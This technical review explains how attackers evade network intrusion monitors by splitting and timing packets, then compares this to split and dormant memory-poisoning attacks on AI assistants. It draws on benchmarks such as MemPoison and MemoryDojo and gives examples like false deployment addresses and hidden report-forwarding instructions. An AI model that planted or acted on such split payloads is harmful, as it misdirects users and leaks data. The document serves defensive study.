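An attacker can fill the monitor's memory by opening many connections, leaving a gap in each and sending data beyond it. The monitor has to keep this data because the missing piece may still arrive. Dharmapurikar and Paxson reported in 2005 that Zeek stored such data until it ran out of memory and failed. Snort's first reassembler had a fixed limit of 256 sessions, according to a post on the Snort mailing list by Marty (2004) of Sourcefire, the company that developed Snort. Sourcefire had tested the replacement with more than a million sessions.

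The attacker can also wait. TCP allows an open connection to stay idle indefinitely, but a monitor has to discard its state for an idle connection at some point. Suppose it does so after an hour without traffic, and an attacker sends half of a command, waits 61 minutes and sends the rest. If the end host has kept the connection open, it joins the two halves, but the monitor no longer has the first. A longer timeout would make this harder, but the monitor would have to keep more idle connections in memory, which would make its memory easier to fill.

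The end host also has a timer for fragments. If the monitor gives up before the host does, it will miss a packet that the host later completes. If it waits longer than the host, it may join an old fragment that the host has already discarded to newer ones with the same identification number. The best waiting time is therefore the host's own, which, like the reassembly policy, can differ between hosts.

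Two parts of one product can also have different timers. In the forum post *Snortv3 stream preprocessor drops and session tracking*, Marcan reported that Cisco's firewall kept idle TCP connections for an hour by default, while the Snort engine inside it kept them for three minutes. Marcan reduced some connection problems by raising Snort's timeout to an hour. This is one user's report, made while Cisco was still investigating the problem.

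### Limits in current products

The table shows limits from Suricata's configuration guide for version 8.

| What the setting limits | Value |
|---|---|
| Memory for fragments | 32 MB |
| Wait for missing fragments | 60 seconds |
| Memory for tracking TCP connections | 64 MB |
| Memory for reassembling TCP streams | 256 MB |
| Idle time of an established TCP connection | 3,600 seconds |
| The same, in emergency mode | 300 seconds |
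| Length of each stream that Suricata reassembles | 1 MB |

The 256 MB for reassembly would hold 10 KB from each of about 26,000 connections, or 1 MB from each of 256.

Suricata has a separate memory limit for tracking flows, which are similar to connections but include other protocols. When it reaches this limit, it enters emergency mode and discards idle flows sooner to make room. An attacker who fills this memory therefore has less time to wait before Suricata discards an idle flow. For an established TCP connection, the wait drops from an hour to five minutes.

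To save work on large downloads, Suricata searches for split signatures only in the first megabyte of a stream. This limit is called the depth. Some protocols need a different limit. For Modbus, which industrial equipment uses, the default depth is unlimited because the protocol tends to keep one connection open for a long time. An optional setting called bypass makes Suricata stop inspecting a connection once either side reaches the depth. According to the guide, this can miss important traffic.

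Snort 2, the previous version, also limits how much data can wait in each connection. The defaults in Snort's *readme stream5* are 1 MB and 2,621 segments. The segment limit assumes an average segment of 400 bytes, so if every segment carried two bytes, the queue would fill after about 5 KB. Snort logs a message when it enforces the size limit, so an administrator can at least see that some data went unexamined.

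### Failing open or closed

A passive monitor that reaches one of its limits can only fail open, leaving traffic unchecked, so an attacker can fill its memory and then send an attack that it will not detect. An inline device can fail closed by blocking the traffic instead, but this lets an attacker cut off legitimate users by filling the device's memory.

Suricata's default response to reaching a memory limit depends on whether it is installed inline or passively. According to Suricata's *Exception Policies*, an inline installation drops the whole flow, or only the packet if it can't drop the flow, while a passive installation ignores the condition. The defaults also differ for a connection whose beginning Suricata missed, as would happen after a timeout. An inline installation blocks the connection, and a passive one does not reassemble or search it.

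An administrator can override the general default for each limit separately. The sample settings in Suricata's configuration guide use "ignore" for the memory limits on fragments, connection tracking and reassembly. Copying them into an inline installation would make it fail open at those limits, despite the general default.

Dropping a single packet can also block more traffic than the administrator intended. If Suricata drops the packet that opens a connection, later packets may appear to belong to a connection that started before Suricata did. Suricata then applies its policy for such connections, which by default blocks the rest of the flow.

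### An eviction rule with a guarantee

Dharmapurikar and Paxson looked for a way to limit the harm to legitimate users when an attacker fills the memory of an inline device. Their device allows each connection one gap at a time and drops any packet that would open a second. The sender then has to resend that packet, which slows the connection but does not end it. In the recordings, at least 95% of the connections with gaps never had two at once. One exception was a web server that sent several hundred six-byte pieces in a burst, of which the network lost so many that the connection had 85 gaps.

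The device also limits how much one attacker can store:

- Each connection can store a fixed amount beyond its gap. The main calculation uses 25 KB, which was enough for almost 95% of the gaps.
- Each computer outside the site can have only one connection with a gap at a time. Legitimate computers rarely needed more. At most 0.5% of gaps overlapped in time with a gap on another connection from the same outside computer.
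- When the memory is full, the device evicts a randomly chosen 2 KB page of stored data. An attacker could learn to avoid a predictable rule, but with a random choice, whoever occupies most of the memory loses most of the pages.

Evicting data is dangerous if the end host has already received it, because the attacker could later fill the gap and the host would read a message that the device never searched. The device therefore holds back the first two packets beyond a gap and forwards them only when a third arrives. The host sends a duplicate acknowledgement for each packet it receives beyond the gap, and a TCP sender waits for three of these before it quickly resends the missing data, so holding back two packets does not delay the normal repair of a lost packet.

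If the device evicts a page from a connection with one or two waiting packets, the sender will retransmit them because the host has not seen them. If three or more are waiting, the device has to end the connection. At least 85% of the gaps in the recordings had fewer than three packets waiting, so most evictions would only cause a delay.

The result is a guarantee expressed as the number of computers an attacker must control. With 512 MB of memory and 25 KB per connection, the device can hold the waiting data of about 20,000 attacking connections, each from a different computer. Below that number, it does not evict any legitimate data. From there up to about 130,000 computers, the number needed is approximately

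C = M × √(e / (r × L))

where M is the total memory, L is the memory that legitimate connections are using, r is the rate at which each attacking computer sends data, and e is the number of legitimate pages evicted per second. Doubling the memory doubles the number of computers the attacker needs for the same effect.

Dharmapurikar and Paxson estimated that ending more than 100 legitimate connections per second would take over 100,000 computers, each sending 10 megabits per second. But putting their values into the formula gives about 70,000. Those computers would together send 700 gigabits per second, while most of the recorded links carried one gigabit per second. The attack would therefore block the link long before it did this much damage through the device's memory.

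The guarantee assumes that the attacking computers are outside the site and that the attacker can't complete a TCP handshake from a forged address. It also applies only to an inline device. A passive monitor can't hold packets back, so the end host may already have received any data the monitor evicts.

### Incomplete reassembly in a 2012 test

A monitor with enough memory may still fail to search the whole message. In *Evasion Techniques*, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2012) tested Snort and two commercial products, FortiGate and one made by ZyXEL, with an attack on a mail server. All three blocked the attack in its ordinary form, and they still blocked it when the testers split it into IP fragments or added packets with wrong checksums or low time-to-live values.

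All three missed the attack when the TCP segments were small enough. The largest segments that got past were 91 bytes for one commercial product, 357 bytes for the other and 2 bytes for Snort. The reverse was true in 1998, when all four products caught one-character segments and missed fragments.

The testers had removed Snort's queue limits, so a full queue does not explain its failure. They added print statements to its source code and found that Snort passed 484 bytes of joined text to its signature search when the segments were 3 bytes long, but only 269 bytes when they were 2 bytes long, too few to include the last two parts of the signature. The 1998 test would probably not have exposed this fault, because the whole request had 17 characters and the signature was much shorter.

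A second test used an attack on a file server, again split into 2-byte segments. One commercial product raised all its usual alerts, the other raised none, and Snort raised four of six. These versions are long out of date, but the results show why developers need to test reassembly with many segment sizes. Cheng and colleagues also noted that the burst of small segments could itself trigger an alert.

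### Searching for parts of a signature

Six years earlier, Varghese and colleagues had used small packets as a warning sign in a method called Split-Detect. It divides each signature into equal parts and searches each packet separately for any part. Only suspicious connections go to a slower processor for full reassembly.

For example, the 16-character signature `GET /cgi-bin/phf` splits into four parts: `GET` with the following space, `/cgi`, `-bin` and `/phf`. If an attacker cuts the signature once, at least three parts remain whole, and the search finds them. To hide all four, the attacker has to cut inside each one. A packet from the middle of the signature can then hold at most six characters, such as `cgi-bi`, because one more character at either end would complete `/cgi` or `-bin`. In general, if each part has *p* characters, a packet that avoids them all can hold at most 2*p* − 2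 characters. The attacker must either send a recognisable part or several very small packets.

Small packets are common in ordinary traffic, so Split-Detect does not react to just one. After the first, it counts another small packet only if that packet lies within a signature's length of the previous small one in the stream, or if something arrived out of order between the two. The second condition matters because an attacker could send every other piece first and separate them with large packets that never reach the host. If signatures are split into *K* parts, Split-Detect diverts the connection when the count reaches *K* − 1. It also sends a copy of every small packet to the slower processor, so that processor already has the earlier pieces when it takes over.

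The first stage has to track only connections that have sent a small packet. In simulations on recorded traffic from four networks, these made up between 5% and 8% of connections on three networks and 21% on the fourth. Tracking 5% of a million connections would take 7.5 million bits, which fits on a single chip. A conventional table needs at least 128 million bits, and probably ten times that if the device also normalizes traffic. With one typical group of settings, Split-Detect diverted or copied between 3% and 12% of the data, depending on the network.

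But Varghese and colleagues ran these simulations without any signature parts installed, so the results don't count connections diverted because they contain a part by chance. In the example above, `GET` and a space would divert nearly every ordinary web request. They recommended leaving such common text out of the parts, but they did not measure how many harmless connections would still match.

Varghese and colleagues proved that Split-Detect catches every way of splitting a signature, under three assumptions, including that the signature is an exact string or has a fixed length. They thought that extensions could cover 60 to 80% of the rules in two databases they examined. Cheng and colleagues point out that methods of this kind still fail if the attacker writes the same request in a different encoding.

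The second assumption is that the monitor may act without receiving the first and last parts of the signature. Those parts can be at the edges of large packets that the first stage forwarded without copying. In the example, the remaining text is `/cgi-bin`, which also occurs in many harmless requests. Longer signatures reduce this problem. The first stage could also copy the beginning and end of every packet, but this would divert about 10% more traffic.

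The third assumption is that end hosts refuse conflicting data. If they accept it, an attacker can send large overlapping packets that each contribute only one byte to the final message, so no small packets appear. Varghese and colleagues suspected that a monitor could not detect such overlaps without keeping a record of every connection, which they were trying to avoid. They proposed that each host keep a copy of the last data it delivered to a program, compare any overlapping data with it and reset the connection if the two differ. They expected this to be easy to program but hard to get widely adopted.

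## Should inspection move to the computer that reads the message?

Having end hosts compare overlapping data before accepting it would move a small part of the monitor's work to them, while host-based detection moves all of it. A program on the end host looks for attacks in the data the host has already received and joined together, so it does not have to predict which pieces arrived or which of two conflicting versions the host kept. In the example of the two shop notices, the program would see whichever word the host had read, `open` or `shut`. Checking all the memory entries an assistant has retrieved for one query would have a similar advantage.

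### Detection on the host

Host-based systems mostly work with records of what the computer does. Vigna and Kruegel (2005), in *Host-based Intrusion Detection*, distinguish operating system records, such as those of logins and file changes, from records that individual applications produce. They give the example of an attack on Unix computers, where a file called `.rhosts` can let a remote user log in without a password. The detection system watches for three events: someone writes such a file in another user's directory, the login program starts, and the login program reads the file. The system raises an alarm after the third event, however many packets the attacker used to write the file.

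In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley and colleagues agreed that running detection software on every host would remove the ambiguity. But they thought this meant giving up network intrusion detection, whose great advantage is that a few monitors on key links can watch a whole site cheaply. They also expected host-based systems to be hard to deploy and manage.

Vigna and Kruegel add that the software has to suit each operating system and version, and that it can slow the computer down. It may also miss an attack spread across many hosts. For example, someone who tries one password on each of a thousand computers causes only one failed login on each. A central system could combine the records from all the hosts, but the site would have to build and maintain it.

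None of these objections concerns accuracy. Handley and colleagues set the option aside because they wanted to find out whether purely network-based detection could remain viable, and they did not compare the costs.

### Reports from the host to the monitor

Paxson (2007), writing on the IDS mailing list, described a middle course in which the end host and the monitor work together in real time. Paxson listed it as a fourth approach, after normalization, probing hosts in advance and bifurcating analysis, but leaned towards normalization.

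*Enhancing the Accuracy of Network-based Intrusion Detection with Host-based Context* (Dreger, Kreibich and colleagues, 2005) describes such a system, which Paxson's research group had already built. Zeek turns traffic into events, such as a new connection or a request for a web page, and applies the site's rules to them. The group extended it so that programs on other computers can send it events too. These programs only report what happened and Zeek does the analysis, so an administrator can change the rules in one place, and reporting an event takes a computer little more work than writing a line in a log.

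Dreger and colleagues connected Zeek to Apache, a widely used web server. For every request, Apache sent Zeek:

- the network addresses and ports of the connection
- the request as it arrived
- the page address after Apache had decoded it
- the name of the file that Apache served
- the reply code, which shows whether the request succeeded

Zeek searched the decoded page address for signatures. It also extracted its own version of the address from the packets and raised an alert if the two differed.

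A comparison at this level can catch more than reassembly mistakes. Web standards let a client replace a character with a percent sign and the character's number in hexadecimal, so `/%68ours` is another way to write `/hours`. A monitor could reassemble the request correctly and still miss the signature `/hours` if it did not decode the address. Apache has to decode the address to find the page, so its report contains `/hours`. But the comparison does not show whether a difference comes from the encoding, the TCP segments or the IP fragments.

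Apache can also report facts that no packet contains. A server may redirect requests by its own rules, so the file it serves can differ from the one requested. To predict which file the server will return, a monitor would need the server's configuration and the layout of its files.

### How the combination performed

Dreger and colleagues ran the system for two weeks on two web servers at the Technical University of Munich. One handled 20,000 to 30,000 requests a day and the other 5,000 to 6,000. Zeek could find signatures in Apache's reports even with its own web analysis switched off. Switching it off could save a lot of processor time, because it can multiply Zeek's processor use by four to six. Zeek could also detect suspicious requests in encrypted sessions for the first time, because Apache had decrypted them.

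Apache and Zeek sometimes extracted different addresses, but none of the differences affected security. Most came from people checking whether the server would relay traffic to other sites. Their requests included a full web address, which Apache shortened and Zeek did not. Apache also expanded some addresses, for example by adding `index.html` to a directory name, so Dreger and colleagues gave Zeek a table of these expansions.

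Dreger and colleagues then tried three tools that disguise web requests. Apache and Zeek both handled the disguises, with a few differences in how they wrote the result. These tools changed the text of the requests, not the packets, so the tests did not include conflicting fragments or segments. Comparing Apache's output with Zeek's should reveal a conflict that changes the address, because Apache reports the version it read, but the study did not demonstrate this. They also warned that harmless differences might become a problem at a larger site with more varied servers. For example, Microsoft's web server accepted encodings that Zeek could not decode.

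The reports added little overhead. Apache needed about 2 milliseconds to handle a simple request, and sending a report added about 0.3 milliseconds. Reports averaged 455 bytes each, or about 7.3 megabits per second at 2,000 requests per second. The paper says under 1 Mbps, which is correct only if the unit is megabytes per second.

In another test, the researchers slowed Zeek to 0.2 seconds per event. Apache did not slow down, because it kept at most 1,000 waiting reports and discarded the oldest when the queue was full. This protects the website, but detection fails open, so an attacker who could overload Zeek might push the report of an attack out of the queue. Even without a queue, a report that contains the reply code comes too late to block the request.

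Dreger and colleagues also proposed, but did not build, a change to the host's network software that would make it send the monitor a checksum of each reassembled stream. The monitor could compare this with a checksum of its own version, and the single change would cover every program on the host. In the shop example, if the monitor had reassembled `open` and the host had reassembled something else, the checksums would differ, but they would not show what the host had reassembled. The comparison would detect the kind of mismatch that Aubard and colleagues later measured.

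### What encryption changed

Encrypted sessions were a special case in 2005 but are now normal. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts HTTPS web connections. When TLS runs over TCP, it encrypts the data before TCP divides it into segments. The TCP headers stay readable, so a passive monitor can still put the segments in order, but the reassembled stream is encrypted and a search for `/hours` finds nothing.

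*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of page visits in Google's Chrome browser that use HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and has changed little since. For public websites alone, it was 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac. These figures count page visits in one browser, so they do not measure the encrypted share of all network traffic. The unencrypted share of visits may shrink further, since Chrome now asks users for permission before it makes an unencrypted web connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*).

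QUIC, a newer protocol that can replace TCP, hides more from the monitor. HTTP/3, the latest version of the web protocol, runs on QUIC, and Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, reported that 21% of the requests it received in 2025 used HTTP/3. *Manageability of the QUIC Transport Protocol* (Kühlewind and Trammell, 2022) explains that QUIC encrypts packet numbers and acknowledgements as well as the data, so a passive monitor cannot reassemble the stream. A normalizer cannot rewrite the contents either, because the receiver discards any QUIC packet altered on the way. Devices on the network also cannot see when a QUIC connection ends, so those that keep state for it have to rely on a timeout.

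### Decrypting proxies

An organisation that wants to inspect encrypted messages can decrypt them in transit. *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019), a notice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes TLS inspection as decrypting incoming traffic, inspecting it and encrypting it again. A device that does this, called a decrypting proxy, accepts the client's connection as if it were the server, then opens a second connection to the real server.

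The proxy is therefore an end host. If the client sends conflicting TCP segments, the proxy keeps one version and sends it to the server in a new stream. This removes the conflict, as a normalizer would. The proxy can still misinterpret the message, for example by decoding a web address differently from the server.

To inspect employees' web browsing, an organisation has to configure each computer to trust certificates that the proxy issues. The browser can then check only the proxy's certificate and depends on the proxy to check the website's. CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* warns that a product that checks these certificates badly can affect every system behind it. The proxy can also read employees' private messages, including those to a bank or a doctor, so a break-in there could expose many people at once.

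For its own servers, an organisation can instead give a passive monitor the keys. In older versions of TLS, the server's long-term key was often enough to decrypt recorded traffic, but TLS 1.3 uses temporary keys for each connection. NIST's guide *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Newhouse, 2025) covers both passive decryption and decrypting proxies. Passive decryption brings back the reassembly problem. If the monitor keeps a different version of a segment than the server does, it cannot correctly decrypt that part of the stream.

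Some engineers object to any decryption on the network. During a discussion on the TLS standards group's mailing list about a draft of the NIST guide, Preuß Mattsson argued that any inspection has to happen within the endpoints, with authenticated access to as little data as possible. Apache's reports to Zeek come closer to this than a proxy does, because they contain a few facts about each request and leave out the pages the server sends back.

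The table compares a proxy with detection software on the host.

| | Decrypting proxy | Software on the host |
|---|---|---|
| What it can inspect | Decrypted messages that pass through it | Messages after decryption, and the activity of files and programs |
| Conflicting TCP segments | The proxy chooses one version | The host has already chosen |
| Privacy | One device can read many people's messages | The software may also record activity that never reaches the network |
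| Upkeep | The proxy itself, and its certificate on each client computer | An installation on each computer, for each operating system |
| If an attacker controls the host | Continues to inspect traffic, but the attacker can add another layer of encryption | The attacker may switch it off or falsify its records |

The last row is the main security argument against relying on the host alone. Vigna and Kruegel explain that on most operating systems, an attacker who gains administrator rights can change any part of the system, including the detection software. Some rootkits, which are collections of attackers' tools, replace the programs an administrator would use to find them. If the host sends its records to another machine immediately, the attacker cannot erase those already sent, but later records are unreliable. A monitor could compare these later records with unencrypted traffic, as Zeek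 did with Apache's reports, but it would need the keys to check them against encrypted traffic.

### What network reassembly is still good for

Much traffic inside organisations is still unencrypted. Thompson and colleagues report that most web traffic to devices on local networks uses plain HTTP. One reason is that many networks use the same private addresses, such as 192.168.0.1, so nobody can get a publicly trusted certificate for one. A monitor on an internal link can still reassemble and search this traffic, with the same risk of putting conflicting pieces together incorrectly. It can also search traffic that a proxy has decrypted, if the proxy sends it a copy.

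A monitor that cannot read the contents of traffic can still record connection metadata, such as the addresses at each end and the time and amount of traffic. This could reveal that a computer has started sending large amounts of data to an unfamiliar address.

The monitor can often also find the website's name, which the client usually includes in its first TLS message. Reading the name may require reassembly. QUIC encrypts this message with a key that anyone on the path can calculate from public information, but the message may be spread over several packets and arrive out of order. Kühlewind and Trammell explain that the monitor has to decrypt the packets and use the position and length of each piece to join them. A newer TLS extension encrypts the name so that the monitor cannot read it.

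## Do harmful instructions split across memory entries pass screening?

Attackers can split harmful text across several inputs to a language model. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) calls this payload splitting. In its example, someone scatters parts of an instruction across a résumé, and a model that reads the whole résumé recommends the applicant regardless of qualifications.

A split payload in memory is a harmful instruction or false belief divided among several entries, each plausible by itself, that takes effect when the assistant retrieves them together. The parts can arrive in different conversations. Write-time screening that judges one entry at a time may pass every part, just as a network monitor that searches single packets misses a signature split across two.

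In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often harmful instructions split across memory entries succeed. Their benchmark is a fixed set of test cases for attacks that plant false or harmful entries in an assistant's memory. An unrelated 2026 paper of the same name, *MemPoison*, is about a single attack method. *MemIncept* also found that entries that look harmless individually can steer an assistant when combined.

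### Single, split and dormant entries

Gao and colleagues divide the attacks into three levels. In their main example, an attacker wants the assistant to give out the wrong address for deploying a company's software. At the first level, one entry states that the production system has moved to the attacker's address. This may contradict what the assistant already has in memory, and a check could detect that contradiction.

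At the second level, the attacker states in separate conversations that the company has two deployment environments, that the new one responds faster, and that the new one has a certain address. If a user later asks for the fastest place to deploy, the assistant may combine the three statements and answer with the attacker's address.

The third level is a single entry that stays dormant until a particular situation arises, such as an instruction to send a blind copy of each end-of-month financial report to an outside address. This payload is not split, but its harm also comes later. If screening fails on split entries only because of that delay, it should fail about as badly on dormant ones.

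### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has 1,227 cases: 353 with a single harmful entry, 253 with split entries and 621 with a dormant entry. Each case contains harmless background entries, the attacker's entries, and a later task with a correct answer and the answer the attacker wants. The attacker's text arrives in a user's message, a tool's output or a message from another AI agent. The attacker cannot edit the memory directly.

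Gao and colleagues ran each case on ten language models and three kinds of memory store, with and without the attacker's entries. One store keeps each text whole, another breaks it into separate facts, and the third keeps the text along with notes and summaries. For each task, the assistant normally retrieves the three entries that best match the wording of the request.

The corruption rate is the share of answers that match what the attacker wanted. A simple program checks for a match by comparing words. Two people also labelled 800 of the answers. When both considered an answer clearly correct or clearly corrupted, the program nearly always gave the same label. But it also counted as corrupted 63 answers that both people found ambiguous, so the published rates may be somewhat too high.

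Without the attacker's entries, the models gave the correct answer 94.40% of the time. With those entries and no defence, the corruption rate was 62.55%. GPT-5 had the highest rate, 66.87%, and the older GPT-4o the lowest, 54.67%, so more capable models were not reliably safer. The rate was 67.91% for the store that kept texts whole and 56.58% for the one that broke them into facts.

### What the defences stopped

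Gao and colleagues tested twelve defences, and the table shows five of them. With no defence, single and split entries had different corruption rates, so the table also gives each defence's reduction relative to that baseline. The combined defence uses the consistency check, the novelty filter and source weighting.

| Defence | Single entry: corruption | Single entry: reduction | Split entries: corruption | Split entries: reduction |
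|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | – | 51.73% | – |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.77% | 89% | 22.54% | 56% |
| Model judge at writing | 12.11% | 73% | 22.42% | 57% |
| Novelty filter at writing | 41.07% | 9% | 20.41% | 61% |
| Source weighting at retrieval | 43.70% | 4% | 17.04% | 67% |
| Combined defence | 3.94% | 91% | 11.64% | 77% |

Splitting a harmful instruction across memory entries makes the consistency check less effective but does not defeat it. The check removes 89% of the corruption from single entries and 56% from split ones. Gao and colleagues call this weakness a structural blind spot, because a check must either admit plausible parts or block harmless information.

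Many of the cases share a scenario, so a few scenarios could have distorted the averages. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated them, giving equal weight to each group of related cases. With the consistency check, the corruption rate was still higher for split entries (22.68%, 95% confidence interval 17.78 to 28.06) than for single ones (3.98%, 2.00 to 6.52).

Delay alone does not seem to explain why screening works less well on split entries. The consistency check removed 64% of the corruption from dormant entries and the model judge removed 75%, both more than for split entries. Under the consistency check, the corruption rate for dormant entries fell from 76.72% to 27.80%, which was still higher than the rate for split entries because dormant entries started higher.

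### Why checks at writing catch some parts

The consistency check compares each new entry with trusted entries already in memory and adds up scores for three warning signs. Shared words contribute up to 0.45, a conflicting detail such as a different address up to 0.35, and words that indicate a change, such as "replace", up to 0.20. The check rejects the entry if the total exceeds 0.58.

A single entry that announces a new production address can show all three signs. The entry about the faster environment contains no address and announces no change, so it cannot score above 0.45 and always passes. The entry with the attacker's address could score up to 0.80. If the check rejects that entry, the other two can't lead the assistant to the attacker's server.

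If a payload needs all of its parts to work, the attacker risks losing the whole payload each time a check examines a part. For example, if a check has an independent 25% chance of rejecting each of three parts, the chance that it rejects at least one is 1 − 0.75<sup>3</sup>, or about 58%. This may be why the novelty filter, which looks for unfamiliar words and addresses, did so much better against split entries than against single ones.

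The model judge was Qwen3-8B, a small language model. It received the new entry, a label for its source and a shortened summary of the existing memory. When the last part of a split payload arrived, the earlier parts were already in memory, so a more capable judge with a fuller view of the memory might detect more of these payloads.

Seeing more text does not guarantee that a screener will catch a split attack. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a judge that read one session at a time with one that read the whole log. Both judges' detection rates fell by about half when a program had reworded the sessions so that each looked harmless alone. The test was small, with two sets of 54 scenarios and one family of models.

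### Weighting entries by source

Source weighting acts at retrieval and doesn't reject any entries. It multiplies each entry's relevance score by a trust weight for its source: 1.0 for the background entries, 0.9 for summaries, 0.7 for user messages, 0.4 for tool outputs and 0.3 for messages from other agents. The assistant then retrieves the three highest-scoring entries.

This method hardly helped against single entries, probably because a relevant entry often stayed in the top three even with a lower score. A split payload needs several places in the top three, so losing one can stop it. The method also lowers the rank of genuine updates from tools and other agents, and it depends on a reliable record of provenance. Dash and colleagues found that current systems lack such a record.

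### Removing one entry, then two

To find out whether the harm really came from a combination, Gao and colleagues took entries out of the retrieved set and ran the task again. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the attacker's. The effect of an entry is the drop in this score when it is missing. For two entries A and B, the interaction is

interaction = (drop without A) + (drop without B) − (drop without both)

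The table works this out for three invented pairs.

| | Both entries needed | Separate effects | Either entry enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score without A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Score without B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Score without both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Interaction | 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 |

When the harm needs both entries, removing either one has the same effect as removing both, so the interaction is positive and equal to the joint drop. In the benchmark's split cases, the joint drop averaged 0.478 and the interaction averaged 0.176. The positive interaction supports the claim that the entries work together, but it is well below the joint drop, so the harm in the average pair did not depend completely on having both entries.

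These figures imply that the two single drops add up to 0.654, or 0.327 each on average. Removing one entry therefore took away about two thirds of the pair's effect, and the remaining entry still produced about a third. In some cases the remaining entry may have been the one with the attacker's address. A payload with most of its harm in one entry is easier to catch when it is written to memory than one that spreads the harm evenly.

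### Retrieving all the parts

A split payload that passes screening can still fail at retrieval. Nothing in memory marks the parts as belonging together, so the assistant may retrieve one without the others. Averaged over the tests of write-time defences, in 38.59% of all split cases every part entered memory but the assistant did not retrieve them all. In 83.6% of the cases where it did retrieve them all, the parts moved its answer towards the one the attacker wanted.

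The removal experiments used only cases where the harmful material had reached the model. In those cases, the corruption rate was 86.22% for split entries and 37.39% for single ones, so split entries were more harmful once they arrived together.

Corruption from split entries rose sharply when Gao and colleagues increased the number of entries retrieved, with the steepest increase starting at around two. The models' accuracy on harmless tasks stayed about the same from one entry upwards, which suggests that these tasks seldom required combining entries. An assistant that retrieved only one entry would be safer but less useful for work that draws on several facts.

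The search method also made a large difference. Gao and colleagues tested Mem0, an open-source memory system, without defences. They compared dense retrieval, which looks for entries with a similar meaning, with a hybrid that also matches keywords. The table gives the corruption rates for split entries when GPT-5 used each method.

| Earlier entries in memory | Dense retrieval | Hybrid retrieval |
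|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.03% | 63.57% |
| 200 | 14.12% | 56.73% |
| 500 | 8.12% | 40.72% |

A larger memory lowered the rate because more harmless entries competed for the three places. Dense retrieval was the safer method in this test, and it also gave more correct answers on the harmless tasks.

### How results vary with the memory system

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems. They built 155 sequences of tasks, such as handling email or making payments, and added one harmful instruction to a tool's output, usually in the first task. They then checked whether the instruction entered memory, whether it came back in later tasks, and whether the agent carried it out.

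A split payload has to get through the same stages as the unsplit instruction tested here. The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna on sequences that stayed within one kind of work. The researchers had not yet adapted the instruction to each system.

| Memory system | Instruction entered memory (share of runs) | Instruction came back (share of later tasks) | Agent carried it out (share of later tasks) |
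|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% |

Mem0 extracts facts from each session and often left the instruction out. Graphiti nearly always stored it, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, which may omit the instruction. A-MEM and Memora can return longer pieces of the original session.

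These differences could matter even more for split payloads. If a payload had two parts, and each was retrieved independently as often as this instruction was, A-MEM would return both parts in about 81% of later tasks and Graphiti in about 11%. The real figures would probably be higher, because parts about the same subject tend to match the same request.

In these runs, the agents carried out the instruction in at most about a quarter of the tasks where they retrieved it. When Yang and colleagues adapted the wording to each memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose in all five systems, to between 9% and 46%.

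A memory that already held about 50 harmless conversations gave some protection. In sequences that mixed several kinds of work, it reduced retrieval in every system. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%, and its agent never carried out the instruction in a later task. With Memora, the agent followed the instruction in only 5% of later tasks but at least once in 45% of the runs, which matters because an attacker may need only one wrong payment.

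Yang and colleagues left testing defences to future work. But their results show that the memory system alone can change the outcome severalfold, which is a reason not to apply Gao and colleagues' percentages directly to another product.

### From test cases to real use

The benchmark's split attacks were hard to construct. Gao and colleagues started with 12,760 candidates of all three types and narrowed them to 2,575 for human review. The reviewers rejected 1,007 and marked 726 for major repairs. Most of those 726 were split cases, whose combined parts often failed to produce the intended harm. Of the 726, 385 entered the final collection.

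The 51.73% corruption rate without defences therefore describes attacks that people had selected and repaired, so an ordinary attempt might fail more often. However, the cases were the same for every defence, and an attacker who knew which check an assistant used could adapt to it, as the attackers in the network research did.

The results also depend on each check's threshold. Gao and colleagues chose thresholds meant to keep 85% of harmless entries in a separate sample. Stricter thresholds would stop more attacks but discard more harmless entries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), which tested defences on assistants that work with health records, warns that a poor threshold can block every entry or miss subtle attacks.

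The harm from losing legitimate memories is easy to underestimate. With the consistency check, accuracy on harmless tasks stayed at 93.71%, but the background entries for those tasks had entered memory unchecked. In a separate test, where the correct answer depended on a legitimate update, Gao and colleagues rejected every new entry, and accuracy was only 2.20%. Even with every new entry rejected, the corruption rate was 3.70%, so the combined defence's 3.94% for single entries may be close to the lowest rate this scoring method can give.

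Neither benchmark measures how often people attempt these attacks. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, written to make assistants remember and recommend particular companies. Links filled in these prompts when users clicked them. The prompts addressed the assistant's memory directly, so they are evidence of memory poisoning in real use but not of split payloads.

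## Which network defences carry over to assistant memory?

Most network defences against split attacks have a counterpart for assistant memory, but researchers have mostly tested the counterparts on single harmful entries. *MemPoison* provides the direct evidence on split entries.

| Network defence | Counterpart for memory | Evidence from split entries |
|---|---|---|
| Reassembly | Check entries together, either before storing a new one or after retrieving a set | A model judge that saw each new entry with a summary of the memory |
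| Connection tracking | Record each entry's source and the entries it came from | Ranking by source, but not by derivation |
| Normalization | Store typed fields instead of free text | A store of separate facts, with results only for all attacks combined |
| Target-based reassembly | Screen with the assistant's own retriever and model | Experiments that explained attacks afterwards |
| Limits on state | Quotas, expiry and quarantine | None |

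### Reading entries together

A joint check would run before a new entry is saved, starting with a search of the memory for entries that the assistant is likely to retrieve alongside it. A model would then read the whole group and decide whether it could lead the assistant to do something harmful. In the deployment example, the model would read the attacker's address together with the statement that the new environment is faster.

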